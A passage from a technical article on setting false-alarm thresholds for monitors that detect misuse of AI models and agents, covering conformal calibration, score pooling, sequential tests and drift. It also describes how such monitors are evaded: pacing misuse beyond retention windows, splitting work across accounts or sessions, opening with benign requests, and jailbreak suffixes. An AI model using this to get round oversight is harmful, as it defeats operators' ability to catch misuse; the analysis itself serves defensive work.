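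The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.01% needs only 9,999 benign conversations, a third of the number in the table. It needs fewer because the guarantee is weaker. The FPR is at most α on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but Bates and colleagues warn that the FPR for the one set the operator has may be higher. With 9,999 conversations and this target, about 37% of calibration sets produce a true FPR above the target. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct stricter p-values that hold for all but a chosen share of calibration sets.

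Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared an average guarantee on false alarms with a stricter one, using mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Both kept false alarms within their limits, and on the mathematical problems the monitor detected more errors with the average guarantee. The average guarantee suits an operator that recalibrates often on fresh data, because lucky and unlucky samples then balance out. An operator that sets a threshold once and keeps it for months should use the stricter guarantee, even if the monitor then detects fewer errors.

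Conformal p-values assume exchangeability, which means that if the new benign case were shuffled in among the calibration cases, no one could pick it out except by chance. A calibration set from August violates this assumption in September if thousands of security students have arrived in between. So does a set of cases cleared by an automatic filter, because the filter has already removed the high-scoring benign ones. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) discusses this selection bias and bounds its effect on the FPR. If the benign distribution has shifted by ε, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the FPR can reach α + ε, where α is the target. A shift of 0.1% hardly matters when the target is 5%, but it could raise an FPR of 0.01% to 0.11%, eleven times the target.

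Exchangeability is harder to defend for misses than for false alarms. Ray's limit on the share of forbidden actions missed assumes that past and future forbidden actions are exchangeable, and an attacker can break that assumption by writing a new kind of attack. A new attack doesn't change the scores of benign users, so a limit on false alarms still holds.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

With 2,000 recorded agent runs, an operator can't certify an FPR of 0.1%. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, can still suggest a threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review the method known as peaks over threshold. The operator picks a high starting point u and looks only at the scores above it. Under mild conditions, if u is high enough, the amounts x by which scores exceed u approximately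 follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + x, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far the excesses spread, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail dies away. A positive ξ means a heavy tail. When ξ is zero the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), and when ξ is negative no score can exceed u − σ/ξ. If N of the n calibration scores lie above u, the alarm threshold t for a target FPR of q is

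t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(N / (q × n))^ξ − 1]

or u + σ × ln(N / (q × n)) when ξ is zero. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) sets alarm thresholds from these same quantities.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 runs score above u, and the fit gives σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0. For a target false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the threshold is u + 1.96. With 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a true value of 0.2 is plausible. If ξ is 0.2 and σ is unchanged, the actual FPR is 0.28%, nearly three times the target. For a target of 0.01%, the actual FPR would be nine times the target. The error grows as the fit is extrapolated further, and the operator has no data there to reveal it.

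Raising u leaves fewer scores to fit, but lowering it brings in ordinary scores that provide little information about the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose u and suggest keeping at least 20 or so scores above it, whatever the sample size. They also note that the tail of a normal distribution approaches its limiting shape, ξ = 0, so slowly that a fit to real samples gives a negative ξ. This matters for long extrapolations, because a Pareto tail matched to a normal distribution at its 1% point sets the threshold for an FPR of one in a million too low, giving a true FPR of about six in a million.

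Some evidence suggests that the tails of language-model behaviour are regular enough to extrapolate from a limited sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used a related tail law to predict how likely the worst queries in a large deployment are to elicit a given behaviour, and its forecasts were frequently accurate. It also cautions that the evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Fitting can also fail outright, as it did for some methods in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024).

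No fit can account for a group of users who are missing from the sample. Suppose one benign conversation in 50,000 comes from a security trainer who pastes in real malware. A sample of 10,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted curve describes only the other users. A target of 0.001% allows 100 false alarms a day in the running example, but the trainers alone would add 200. An extrapolated threshold is reasonable for a mild response such as logging while the operator collects more traffic, but it's a poor basis for blocking users or promising them a false positive rate.

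### Scores that tie

Language models tend to give round numbers when asked for an estimate. Bista and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both older general-purpose models, estimate the probability that an email was phishing. Claude gave 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10, while a small classifier that the researchers trained for the task gave 1,176.

A threshold flags either all cases with the same score or none of them, so the false positive rate can only change in jumps. Suppose 0.2% of benign agent runs score 10 out of 10 and another 0.7% score 9. Flagging only the 10s gives a false positive rate of 0.2%, and flagging the 9s as well raises it to 0.9%. An operator with a limit of 0.5% can flag only the 10s and has to let through every harmful run that scores 9. With a limit of 0.1%, the operator can't flag anything.

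The researchers aimed for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. When they tuned a threshold on Claude's scores for one set of emails, the FPR on the test emails was 4.0%. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced it to 0.8% but also reduced the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, conformal calibration reduced the FPR from 1.5% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the next lower threshold would have flagged too large a block of legitimate emails. The trained classifier met the target with both methods, and conformal calibration barely reduced its detection rate.

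The conformal formula's guarantee still holds if ties count as "at least as high." An operator who takes a threshold from the sorted list can get the same protection by flagging only scores strictly above it. Standard methods of rescaling scores into better probabilities didn't help with Claude, because they preserve the order of the scores and so can't separate two emails with the same score.

A finer score helps. When the researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the monitor detected 73.2% of the bad emails at an FPR of 0.5%. This triples the cost of scoring. Breaking ties at random is cheaper, but it may treat identical emails differently, which is hard to explain to the person whose email was blocked. The detection rates should be read with caution because the good and bad emails came from public collections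 that a simple text classifier could tell apart.

### Misuse hidden in the calibration set

A random sample of traffic contains some misuse, and nobody can read a million conversations to remove it. Misuse tends to score high, so it takes up places at the top of the sorted scores and pushes the threshold up. The service then raises fewer false alarms than it allowed for and misses more misuse.

The size of the effect depends on how the share of hidden misuse compares with the target FPR. In the running example, a million conversations include about 10 harmful ones. With a target of 0.01%, the threshold is the 100th highest score. About six of the top 100 conversations are harmful, too few to move the threshold much. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, almost all of the top 100 would be harmful, and the monitor would catch about 10% of harmful conversations instead of 58%.

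In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) mixed foreign images into six image collections and measured how this contamination affected detection. The target false positive rate was 1%. When 3% of the calibration set was foreign, the actual rate was 0.5%, and a clean set would have allowed about 1.5 times as many detections.

Deleting the top-scoring 3% of the calibration set overcorrected. It removed legitimate images along with the foreign ones, and the FPR rose to 2.7%. The researchers' method was to label the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and delete only the foreign ones. This brought the FPR back to 1.0% and recovered nearly all the lost detections. Labelling 50 random images and calibrating on the clean ones led to no detections, because 50 cases can't produce a p-value below about 2%.

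An operator can copy this with little effort by having reviewers read the highest-scoring items in the calibration set before fixing the threshold. Unlike the foreign images, misuse may be disguised to score low, but that would push the false positive rate only slightly above its limit. By the researchers' formula, if 5% of the set were misuse and all of it scored low, a false positive rate of 1% would rise only to about 1.05%.

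### Gao's test of thresholds fixed in advance

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied the order-statistic rule to monitors that read a model's activations, its text or both. In each of four settings, Gao set thresholds for FPRs of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence and froze them before scoring the test cases. The table shows results for the monitors that combined text and activations. "Detected" is the share of the cases a monitor was meant to predict that it flagged.

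| Setting and what the monitor predicts | Benign calibration units | AUROC | At the 5% setting | At the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: whether an input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | FPR 0.7%, detected 64% | FPR 2.3%, detected 74% |
| LASR: whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | FPR 2.4%, detected 72% | FPR 9.1%, detected 78% |
| AgentDojo: whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 100 | 0.799 | FPR 0%, detected 3% | FPR 20.0%, detected 58% |
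| ST-WebAgentBench: whether an agent's task in a web browser will fail | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao separates three questions that a single AUROC does not distinguish: whether the calibration set can be used to certify a threshold, whether that threshold detects anything, and whether it still holds on new cases.

Certification failed on ST-WebAgentBench because it has only 23 independent benign units, and certifying a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 10% requires 29, while a limit of 5% requires 59. Gao's rule then sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Reporting this as an FPR of zero would be misleading, because readers could take it for perfect performance when no usable threshold was found.

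AgentDojo had enough benign cases, but the thresholds set from them detected very little at the 5% setting. Each case was one task that the agent attempted ten times, and a detection meant flagging at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. A second monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts but detected none of 38 harmful cases. The highest-scoring benign cases had set the threshold, and no harmful attempt scored above it. Even with only 38 cases, zero detections make a true detection rate above about 9% implausible.

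The AgentDojo thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate (FPR) did not transfer to the test tasks. The three main monitors, which read text, activations or both, flagged 14 or 15 of the 75 benign test cases, an FPR of 18.7% to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. A difference between the two sets of tasks is therefore a much better explanation than bad luck in calibration. More data from the calibration tasks wouldn't have fixed this or improved how well the monitors rank cases.

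The study did find some benefit from activation probes. Adding activations to a simple text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Both results were still below the 80% that Gao had required in advance. Gao had seen earlier results on these two benchmarks, so they are weaker tests than the two agent settings. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, but leaving them out changed the detection rates by only about a point.

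The agent results are based on little data. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases on AgentDojo and got 38, all from one type of attack on one small model. At the 10% setting, the activation monitor detected 20 of the 38, which is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 69%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of unit. With one attempt per case instead of ten, and a recalibrated threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 cases at the 5% setting instead of 2 of 38. Gao didn't sample the four settings at random, so we can't infer from them how often monitors fail in general. No attacker in them adapted to the monitor.

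Gao's limits of 5% and 10% are also far too loose for a large service. Certifying a limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 independent benign cases, eight times as many as the largest calibration set in the study. An agent operator that wants a limit that low will probably have to calibrate on its own recorded runs.

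## Combining weak signals over a session, an agent run or an account

The number of false alarms produced by a 0.1% false positive rate depends on whether the rate applies to each message, conversation or account. Suppose each of the 10 million daily conversations in the running example has ten messages. A rate of 0.1% per conversation produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, while 0.1% per message produces at least one false alarm in nearly 100,000 harmless conversations a day. Even at the per-conversation rate, an innocent user who holds 600 conversations in a month has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

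Before setting a threshold, the operator has to decide whether each alarm applies to a message, a session, an agent run or an account. A sensible default is the unit that the response acts on, so the false-alarm rate would be set per message for blocking messages and per account for banning accounts. A longer unit creates more chances for false alarms but also provides more evidence. Whether that evidence improves detection depends on how the operator combines the scores.

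### How false alarms multiply

Let p be the chance that the monitor flags one benign action. If the actions in a run vary independently, a benign run of n actions passes without a false alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so

FPR per run = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an FPR of 5% per action, 23% of benign five-action runs contain a false alarm. The share rises to 40% for ten actions and 64% for twenty. Solving for p gives the rate per action that a limit on the whole run allows:

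p = 1 − (1 − FPR per run)^(1/n)

Holding the FPR to 1% over a run of 100 actions requires an FPR of about 0.01% per action, and a threshold that strict misses more harmful actions. If the run contains one harmful action with a d′ of 2, the monitor catches it 4% of the time. If the monitor had only that action to check, it could use a threshold with an FPR of 1% and would catch it 37% of the time.

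Actions in one run are rarely independent, because they share a task and a user. Gao gives bounds that hold under any dependence:

p ≤ FPR per run ≤ min(1, n × p)

At 5% per action, the FPR for a ten-action run therefore lies between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if every run with a false alarm has one at every action, as when an authorised security test sets off the monitor at each step, and 50% if no run has more than one. An operator who divides the run's FPR limit by the number of actions will always stay within that limit, but the threshold will be stricter than necessary if false alarms cluster. Calibrating on the highest score in each benign run avoids this, because those scores already reflect any clustering.

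False positives that accumulate over a run can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a harmful run contains one harmful action and twenty benign ones. At an FPR of 5% per action, the monitor flags 64% of such runs even if it never detects the harmful action. Gao guards against this by counting alarms on the safe and unsafe attempts in a case separately. A detection rate per run is therefore hard to interpret without the FPR for benign runs of the same length.

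### What pooling can gain

A rule that flags a session when any message crosses a threshold throws away everything below the threshold. Adding the scores keeps it. Suppose every message in a harmful session scores d standard deviations higher on average than a benign message, and the messages vary independently. Over n messages, the gap between the average harmful sum and the average benign one grows to n × d. The standard deviation of the sum grows only to √n, because some of the random variation cancels. Hence

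pooled d′ = n × d / √n = d × √n

With a d′ of 0.5 per message, a monitor that scores each message separately catches 0.5% of harmful messages at an FPR of 0.1%. Pooling 64 messages raises d′ to 4, and the monitor then catches 82% of harmful sessions at an FPR of 0.1% per session.

This gain requires the errors on different messages to be unrelated, and within one account they usually aren't. A toxicologist asks about poisons all day, so if one message scores too high, the next probably will too. If any two messages in a session have a correlation of ρ, among benign and harmful sessions alike, then

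pooled d′ = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

At a ρ of 0.1, the 64 messages carry about as much evidence as nine independent ones, so the pooled d′ is about 1.5 and the monitor catches 5% of harmful sessions instead of 82%. Waiting for more messages hardly helps, because the pooled d′ cannot exceed d / √ρ, or 1.58 here.

Ignoring the correlation also makes the threshold too low. If the operator assumes independence when calculating a threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and ρ is really 0.1, the monitor flags 12.6% of benign sessions. The operator should set the threshold for a pooled score using the pooled scores of whole benign sessions, rather than calculating it from the spread of single-message scores.

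A different kind of evidence improves detection more than additional messages do. If a second monitor scores login times and request rates with the same d′ of 1.5, and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, adding the two scores gives a d′ of 2.1 and a detection rate of 16%.

The operator can also compare an account with its own past. If the correlation comes entirely from steady differences between users, and the operator knows each user's normal level exactly, subtracting that level raises the pooled d′ to 4.2. This helps when a thief takes over an established account, but not when someone opens an account for misuse, because that account has no innocent history.

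### Sums, averages and maxima

The sum works well when the evidence is spread evenly over a session. An agent that takes an administrator's password in one command, during an hour of useful work, leaves evidence in a single place. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the common ways of combining them are:

sum = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

mean = sum / n

maximum = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

rolling-window maximum = the largest mean of any w consecutive scores

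The table compares three of these rules on runs of 100 actions, with each rule's threshold set to give an FPR of 1% per run. The sum would perform the same as the mean because all the runs are the same length. The figures assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and the last column is approximate.

| Harmful pattern | Detected by the mean | Detected by the maximum | Detected by the maximum over windows of 10 |
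|---|---|---|---|
| One action, 4 standard deviations above the benign average | 3% | 61% | 5% |
| Ten consecutive actions, each 1.5 above | 20% | 13% | 90% |
| All 100 actions, each 0.4 above | 95% | 4% | 35% |

In the first row, averaging dilutes the harmful action. The action's score is far outside the normal range, but it moves the mean of 100 actions by only 0.4 of the mean's standard deviation. In the third row, no action looks unusual by itself, so the maximum is almost useless. The window works best on bursts about as long as the window.

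Using the maximum score flags too many long transcripts. If a threshold flags 1% of benign ten-action runs, it flags 18% of benign runs with 200 actions, so people who give an agent long tasks will get most of the interruptions. Setting separate thresholds for short and long runs corrects this. The sum has a similar fault when scores can't be negative. On a scale from 0 to 10, a benign run of 200 actions that average 1 totals 200, while a harmful run of 20 actions that average 6 totals only 120. Over a month, a raw sum mostly picks out the heaviest users.

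In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found both dilution and over-triggering in probes that combine scores over long prompts.

An operator that doesn't know which pattern to expect can run all three rules and give each a third of the allowed FPR. The combined rate stays within the limit by Gao's upper bound. Detection falls modestly, with the maximum catching 51% of the single harmful actions instead of 61% and the mean catching 90% of the evenly spread cases instead of 95%.

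### Deciding while the session is still running

A monitor that pools 64 messages has to wait for all 64, and by then the user may have what they wanted. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, weighs the evidence after every message and stops when there is enough. It keeps a running total L, which starts at zero:

new L = old L + ln(likelihood ratio of the latest score)

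For bell curves of equal width, the added term is d′ × x − d′² / 2, where x is the score in standard deviations above the benign average. Let α be the acceptable FPR per session and β the acceptable share of misses. Wald's two boundaries are approximately

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

The monitor flags the session when L reaches the upper boundary and clears it when L reaches the lower one. While L is between the two, the monitor waits for the next score.

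If the monitor scores an agent's actions with a d′ of 2, and α is 0.1% and β is 10%, the upper boundary is ln(900), or 6.80, and the lower is −2.30. An action with score x adds 2x − 2 to the total.

| Action | Score x | Added to L | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | +2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | +1.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +3.0 | 7.4 |

The monitor flags the run at the fifth action. No single score reached 3.09, the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on one action, so a monitor that applied this threshold to each action separately would not have flagged the run.

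The test also needs fewer messages on average. With a d′ of 0.5 per message and the same error rates as the fixed 64-message sum, Wald's approximations give an average of about 42 messages to reach a decision for harmful sessions and 14 for benign ones. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent scores with known distributions, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

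A one-sided version caps the false positive rate for sessions of any length. The operator drops the lower boundary and flags a session when L reaches ln(1/α), which is 6.91 for an FPR of 0.1%. Across benign sessions, the likelihood ratio averages 1 at every step, so at most one in 1,000 of them ever reaches a ratio of 1,000.

That guarantee depends on the likelihood ratios being right. In the earlier example, messages had a d′ of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.1. If that correlation comes from steady differences between users, about a fifth of benign users score high enough for L to drift upwards. Given enough messages, the one-sided test will flag all of these users.

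Wald's test also assumes that a session is either harmful throughout or not harmful. In the example above, benign actions lower L by 2 on average, so an attacker who begins with two or three ordinary requests can often get the session cleared before the misuse starts. Resetting L to zero whenever it goes negative, instead of clearing the session, prevents this and turns the test into CUSUM, a method for detecting changes.

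### Monitoring across requests in service

Anthropic argues for analysing requests together on the grounds that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. In June 2026 the company began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days so that it could analyse them together. The rule also applied to business customers who previously had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses.

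Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed for enterprise customers. It automatically monitors a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The data can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. The system also looks for agents that go beyond what their user intended, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

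A public beta opened on 23 November 2026. When the monitoring detects a risk, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back. Abdullahi gives the response time as seven days (*Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related data, its head of safeguards for frontier models told Metz (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

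He also said that the software makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. That schedule suits slow campaigns better than fast ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An occasional scan, followed by a review within a week, can expose such an attack but may not interrupt it. Stopping it also requires a check on each request or run.

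Anthropic's September announcement gives no threshold, false positive rate or detection rate for the system, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published some results for its own monitor of agent runs. A small model screens each run, and a larger one examines the suspicious ones together with context such as the user's role and authorisations. In a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the monitor flagged three users. It was right about one, whose agent had terminated a process for everybody in a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that resembled a search for machines to attack.

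One correct flag in three is far better precision than in the running example, but three flags are too few to estimate precision. Snowflake also gives no detection rate, although three other models reviewed every run and passed disagreements to people. In regular use, the system processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36, which a company's security team could manage.

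A second Snowflake trial shows how much context can matter. It covered about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. The monitor found potentially risky activity by every participant but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account.

### When there is no signal to add up

Pooling helps only if the individual requests carry some signal. If every request in a harmful project scores exactly like a benign request, d is zero, and so is d × √n for any n. *Magnet* (2026) studies this case, where a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and completes them in separate sessions, like the person who requested an encryption routine in one conversation and a ransom note in another. The study found that this strategy can work across several domains and model families, and that monitors limited to one session fail because the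 goal isn't visible in any single session.

*Magnet* recommends tracking what a user has gradually got the system to produce, separately from any judgment of the user's intent. The monitor would score the accumulated material as a whole, so an encryption routine and a ransom note together would score higher than the sum of their separate scores. The study also found that when a method compresses past sessions along a single dimension, an attacker can defeat it by adding noisy content until the relevant signal is lost. A running suspicion total has the same weakness if harmless requests can lower it.

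This approach will also flag people doing nothing wrong. A security team building an attack tool for an authorised test accumulates the same capability as a criminal, and the monitor can't tell them apart without outside information.

### What the monitor has to keep

Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data "is not sufficient" against sophisticated misuse. This argument is convincing for split tasks, where the monitor has to read the parts together. It is less convincing for the 64 messages with a d′ of 0.5 each, because the operator can add each message's score to a total and delete the text, storing only one number per account.

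If the operator keeps only scores, it can't rescore old traffic after improving the monitor, and a reviewer has nothing to read when the total crosses the threshold. The total is also sensitive information about a person, and without an expiry date it could stay on the toxicologist's account for years.

Retaining text is harder for customers to accept. Many regulated firms could not use Anthropic's models under the 30-day rule, because letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic had conceded in advance, Metz reports, that the policy posed "real risks to our business success". In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says that its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction individually, and it previews a solution similar to Anthropic's, called Private Safety Processing,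 that would work across interactions. The system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers must provide the storage, as they must with Anthropic's system, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

Moving the storage changes who controls the data and makes the customer responsible for reviewing flags, but the provider's software still has to read the data. Customer review works when the customer is the victim of a stolen key or a runaway agent, but less well when the customer's own management is behind the misuse, because the provider can see that an alert exists but not what it concerns.

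The length of the window matters as much as its location. Suppose an attacker spreads the 64 messages evenly over 120 days. A 30-day window then contains 16 of them, which lowers the pooled d′ from 4 to 2 and the detection rate in any one window from 82% to 14%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't say how long its rolling window is or argue that detection needs 30 days of storage specifically. Keeping the length secret makes it harder for attackers to pace themselves, but prevents customers from judging whether the loss of privacy is worthwhile.

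Abdullahi reports that the beta's window excludes uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and session data from Anthropic's managed agents. Other checks may cover these, but a customer that relies on agents should find out whether they do before assuming the system covers everything.

### Activity spread over several accounts

An attacker can evade detection based on account-level totals by spreading activity across more accounts. If the 64 messages come from eight accounts, each account has a pooled d′ of 1.4 and a 5% chance of being flagged at an FPR of 0.1%. The operator has a 32% chance of flagging at least one account, but each account contains only an eighth of the activity.

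Criminals already work in ways that divide the evidence. Anthropic's misuse report describes a group of data thieves who had their own tools and methods but belonged to one operation. They stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a key is stolen, the owner's ordinary requests dilute the evidence of the thief's. CyberScoop, a security news site, describes another operation in which a lead agent divided the work among parallel agents and kept a memory of the campaign between sessions. The attackers could therefore combine the parts even if the monitor saw each one alone.

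Operators can recover the lost evidence by linking accounts that share payment cards, network addresses or nearly identical prompts, and then adding up the scores of the whole group. If the links are correct, the eight accounts again have a pooled d′ of 4. But incorrect links can group strangers who happen to use the same office network, and a ban on the group then punishes them all.

Searching for groups of accounts again multiplies false alarms. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs. If the operator tested every pair at an FPR of one in a million, it would get about 500,000 false alarms. It should therefore use evidence such as a shared payment card to decide which accounts to combine, and only then look at their scores.

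Related activity at different companies is harder to link when each company keeps its own data. If the scans stay within each customer's storage, as Metz's account suggests, an attacker using keys stolen from eight firms would appear separately in each firm's scans. Anthropic could still compare the alerts it receives, but those would cover only activity that had already crossed a threshold.

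## Why a threshold stops holding when traffic changes

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while benign traffic scores as it did during calibration. Strict thresholds are the most fragile, because a small shift in the scores changes the far tail by a large factor. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 3.09 for an FPR of 0.1%. If the average then moves to m and the standard deviation to s,

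new FPR = 1 − Φ((3.09 − m) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, the FPR becomes 0.48%, and the service in the running example gets 48,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Original FPR | Average rises by 0.5 | Average rises by 1 | Spread grows by a fifth |
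|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% | 0.50% |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 0.33% | 0.097% |

A rise of half a standard deviation in the scores of benign traffic multiplies a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% by 2.5 and an FPR of 0.01% by more than six. Tests at a 5% FPR therefore understate how much the same drift would multiply false positives at a large service, which needs a much lower FPR.

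Scores can also fall. If every score in the running example, harmful or benign, drops by one standard deviation, false alarms fall to about 200 a day and the detection rate falls from 80% to 44%. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed, and the operator may welcome having fewer alarms.

A change in the base rate, by contrast, changes only precision and the threshold that minimises expected loss, not the FPR or the detection rate. Precision falls about tenfold whether harmful conversations become ten times rarer or the FPR rises tenfold. The operator can tell the two apart by counting flags, which stay near 10,000 a day in the first case and rise to about 100,000 in the second.

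### Real users and new tasks

An operator that has no traffic yet may calibrate on a public collection of ordinary requests. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The MTK detector's FPR on the ToxicChat prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

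Chance in the calibration sample explains little of this. With only 200 prompts, an FPR of up to about 9% would be unsurprising, but most of the ToxicChat results were higher. MTK also had a lower FPR when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Part of the cause is that MTK and the simple probe had Dolly prompts among their benign examples. Other Dolly prompts therefore scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low.

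The researchers then recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. The last column of the table lists the attack families with at least 50 attacks where MTK still caught less than a fifth of them.

| Model | MTK's FPR, Dolly threshold | FPR after recalibration | Average detection after recalibration | Families mostly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57% | Added suffixes (SAA), translation into Zulu |
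| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74% | Added suffixes (SAA) |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 61% | Evolved templates (AutoDAN), split requests (DrAttack) |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55% | Added suffixes (SAA), translation into Zulu |

Recalibration fixed the false alarms, but it also showed how much the earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold that flagged harmless requests too. With the Dolly threshold, average detection on Llama-2 had been 96.5%. Large gaps remained after recalibration. On Llama-3, MTK caught 97% of 850 harmful requests in their plain form but 0.7% of the same requests with suffixes attached.

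A threshold can also stop working when an agent gets new tasks. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail meant to catch planted instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. It flags a reply whose wording overlaps heavily with the records the agent has retrieved. Xiao set a threshold for each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 192 legitimate email replies from each, and DonkeyRail flagged none of them. On 192 new legitimate replies per model, it flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%) at the same thresholds.

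A threshold above all 192 calibration scores would have kept the false positive rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence, if the replies had been independent and the new ones had resembled those used for calibration. But Xiao changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the records the replies drew on, so either change could have caused the false positives. In an earlier run, where calibration and test shared their request templates, no legitimate test reply was flagged. Gao's monitors for planted instructions also failed on new tasks, where false positive rates reached 20% despite a limit of 10%.

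The stricter, calibrated threshold also eliminated nearly all of DonkeyRail's detections. Luna produced 19 replies that led two later agents to carry out the planted instruction. DonkeyRail caught 11 of them at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold.

### When the monitored model changes

An update to the monitored model can change the scores even when traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of an open model, set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, and applied both unchanged to the next version. In 18 comparisons across 16 updates, the rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven.

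The FPR rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The AUROC slipped only from 0.917 to 0.911. The only large fall in FPR, to about an eighteenth of its old value, came between two releases of the instruction-following version. The detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. An operator who rechecked only the AUROC would have approved the probe both times.

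Changes in the average and spread of benign scores account for much of the change in FPR, in line with the arithmetic at the start of this section. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new average and spread, then compared the resulting FPR with the real one. The estimated change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 tests. In the 22 tests where the FPR had moved noticeably, the method worked in 17, but in only nine when it adjusted the average alone. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the FPR back to its target, as covered in the next section.

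The evidence is less clear on how often a commercial service should expect this. Eight of the nine comparisons that began with an untuned base model failed, compared with three of nine in a second set that mostly began with instruction-following models. The second set is closer to an ordinary product update, but the two sets also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts. Safety training may disrupt a threshold more than general instruction training does. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on one safety data set, the FPR in the worst-affected layer of the model was more than ten times its target, compared with 1.4 times after the same amount of general instruction training. Those figures come from one base model, with one training run each.

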